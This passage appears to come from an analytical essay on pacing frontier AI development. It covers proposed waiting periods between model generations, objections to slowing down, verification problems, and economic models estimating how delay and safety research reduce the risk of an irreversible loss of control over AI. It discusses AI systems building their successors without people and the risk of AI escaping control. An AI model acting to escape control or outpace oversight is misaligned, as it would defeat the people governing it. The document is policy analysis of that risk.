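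Dario Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without people. He still rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

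Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes the limit as a waiting period. Anthropic now keeps each new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The effect depends on how long a generation of models takes. The table shows how often new generations would arrive, compared with one a year, if AI did nine months of software research in 11 days, as in the earlier example.

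| Waiting period | With three months of training | With one month of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6x | 8.9x |
| 14 days | 3.1x | 6.6x |
| 60 days | 2.3x | 3.6x |
| 90 days | 1.9x | 2.8x |

These figures overstate the slowdown because they leave out the research that the previous model would continue to do during the wait. But however fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year in which each new model helps to build the next. A fixed wait therefore rules out the runaway growth that Ord describes, though it does not limit how much each round achieves.

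Whether 90 days is long enough depends on how quickly people find problems. The public did not hear of the Medicare breach for 97 days, so a regulator that relied on public reports would have been too late.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve security and alignment (making the model pursue the goals its developers intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would cap AI's capability, but institutions might still have little time to adapt before AI reached the cap.

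### Objections to slowing down

The main objection to slowing AI is that rivals will not wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up much of a lead of a few months. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries.

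Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was written for companies with this worry. A law requiring every American company to slow down would deal with that problem but would not bind foreign companies.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Scientific American noted that an earlier call from Anthropic for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to go public. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that strict rules would favour companies with large legal teams and that nobody would control the regulator. Mowshowitz (2026) supports regulation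 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks that Anthropic's own standards are far too low and that its race to build superintelligence pushes others to race too. These doubts are a reason to prefer enforceable rules to promises, but they do not show that slower development would be a mistake.

A slowdown would be hard to verify because AI research leaves little trace outside a data centre. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets out what an inspector would have to check under different rules. A pause would require confirming that no chips were training or improving models. A rule that companies do research with older models would require knowing which model the researchers were using, and a limit on risk would require estimating the danger itself. IFP recommends building a data centre designed for inspection. Like Chan and colleagues, it wants governments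 to develop verification methods before they need them.

Slowing down also postpones benefits. If a three-month delay moves an AI-produced cure from June to September, people who needed it over the summer go without. IFP replies that pacing the riskiest research could leave more chips and staff for applications such as medicine. This is plausible for products built with existing models, but not for discoveries that need newer ones.

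The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A reader of its blog objected that no law allows this. Congress could pass such a law as quickly as it acted in 2008, if it saw the same urgency.

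### Acting before takeoff

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human coders is mid-2028, about a year and a half after Amodei's second essay. If a government proposed a law in December 2026 and took as long as the EU took with the AI Act, it could not enforce the law until early 2032. A change made as quickly as the EU's recent amendment would take effect before mid-2028.

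*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people must prepare for some problems now rather than leave them all to future AI systems. Defences that depend on physical work need the most time. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so an early start may matter less.

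IFP favours preparations that would be worthwhile even if AI research never accelerated. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and to spend more on defences against cyberattacks and disease. If takeoff never came, this public spending would be a much smaller loss than a long pause would have been.

#### What extra months would buy

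Gan, an economist, tries to estimate the value of delay. His two papers use the same model of takeoff, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The model borrows its main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI. In simplified form, the danger at any moment is

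danger per month = (danger of running the current AI + danger of advancing it) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. When companies spend 5% of their computing on safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year's research cuts the danger of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. If they spent all their computing on safety, the danger would halve every 2.9 months.

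The next table shows the chance of catastrophe if every company waited at the start of takeoff and then developed AI at the original pace. The figures are calculated with Gan's formulas and inputs.

| Wait at the start of takeoff | 5% of computing on safety during the wait | All computing on safety during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Six weeks | 71% | 63% |
| Six months | 57% | 29% |
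| One year | 40% | 9% |

Waiting early is relatively safe in this model because the first systems pose little danger, and what people learn while waiting protects them from everything that follows. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months at full speed. Pausing at that point would avoid the danger of advancing further, but a highly capable system would still be running.

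In his first paper, Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the danger to about 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In the policy he studies most closely, companies first put all their computing into safety, then follow the path they would have taken at full speed. Because their computing quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, for capability research and can put the rest into safety. With safety research somewhat less productive than in the table, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Over five years, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services, including all of it in the first two years.

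In the second paper, three companies racing each other get through takeoff in 18 months. If they had to follow a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

That common rule is extremely strict. By Gan's formula, a takeoff of 69 months requires companies to cut capability research from 50% of their computing to about 0.06%. Cutting that share to 25% would add only four months, because the supply of chips keeps growing. Amodei's proposals are far too lenient to stretch takeoff to 69 months.

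All these results depend on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan set its productivity at 0.086 so that a one-year delay would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a reduction based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. The table therefore shows what follows from that judgement but is not evidence for it. At half that productivity, companies would need to do nothing but safety research for about 34 months to meet the limit on danger. The regulator's deadline allows 30 months in total, so the regulator could not keep to both the deadline and the limit.

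If safety research achieved nothing, slowing takeoff would increase the risk, because half of the danger in the model comes from the time capable systems spend running. If takeoff at full speed still carried a 75% risk, stretching it evenly from 18 months to 36 would double that half of the danger and raise the risk to about 88%.

A less careful rival could also reverse the result. The first paper accounts for rivals only through its one-year deadline, which is based on an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates the leader's lead at four to eight months. If the leader waited longer than that lead and the rival spent less on safety, the extra months could increase the danger even if the leader's own research went well.
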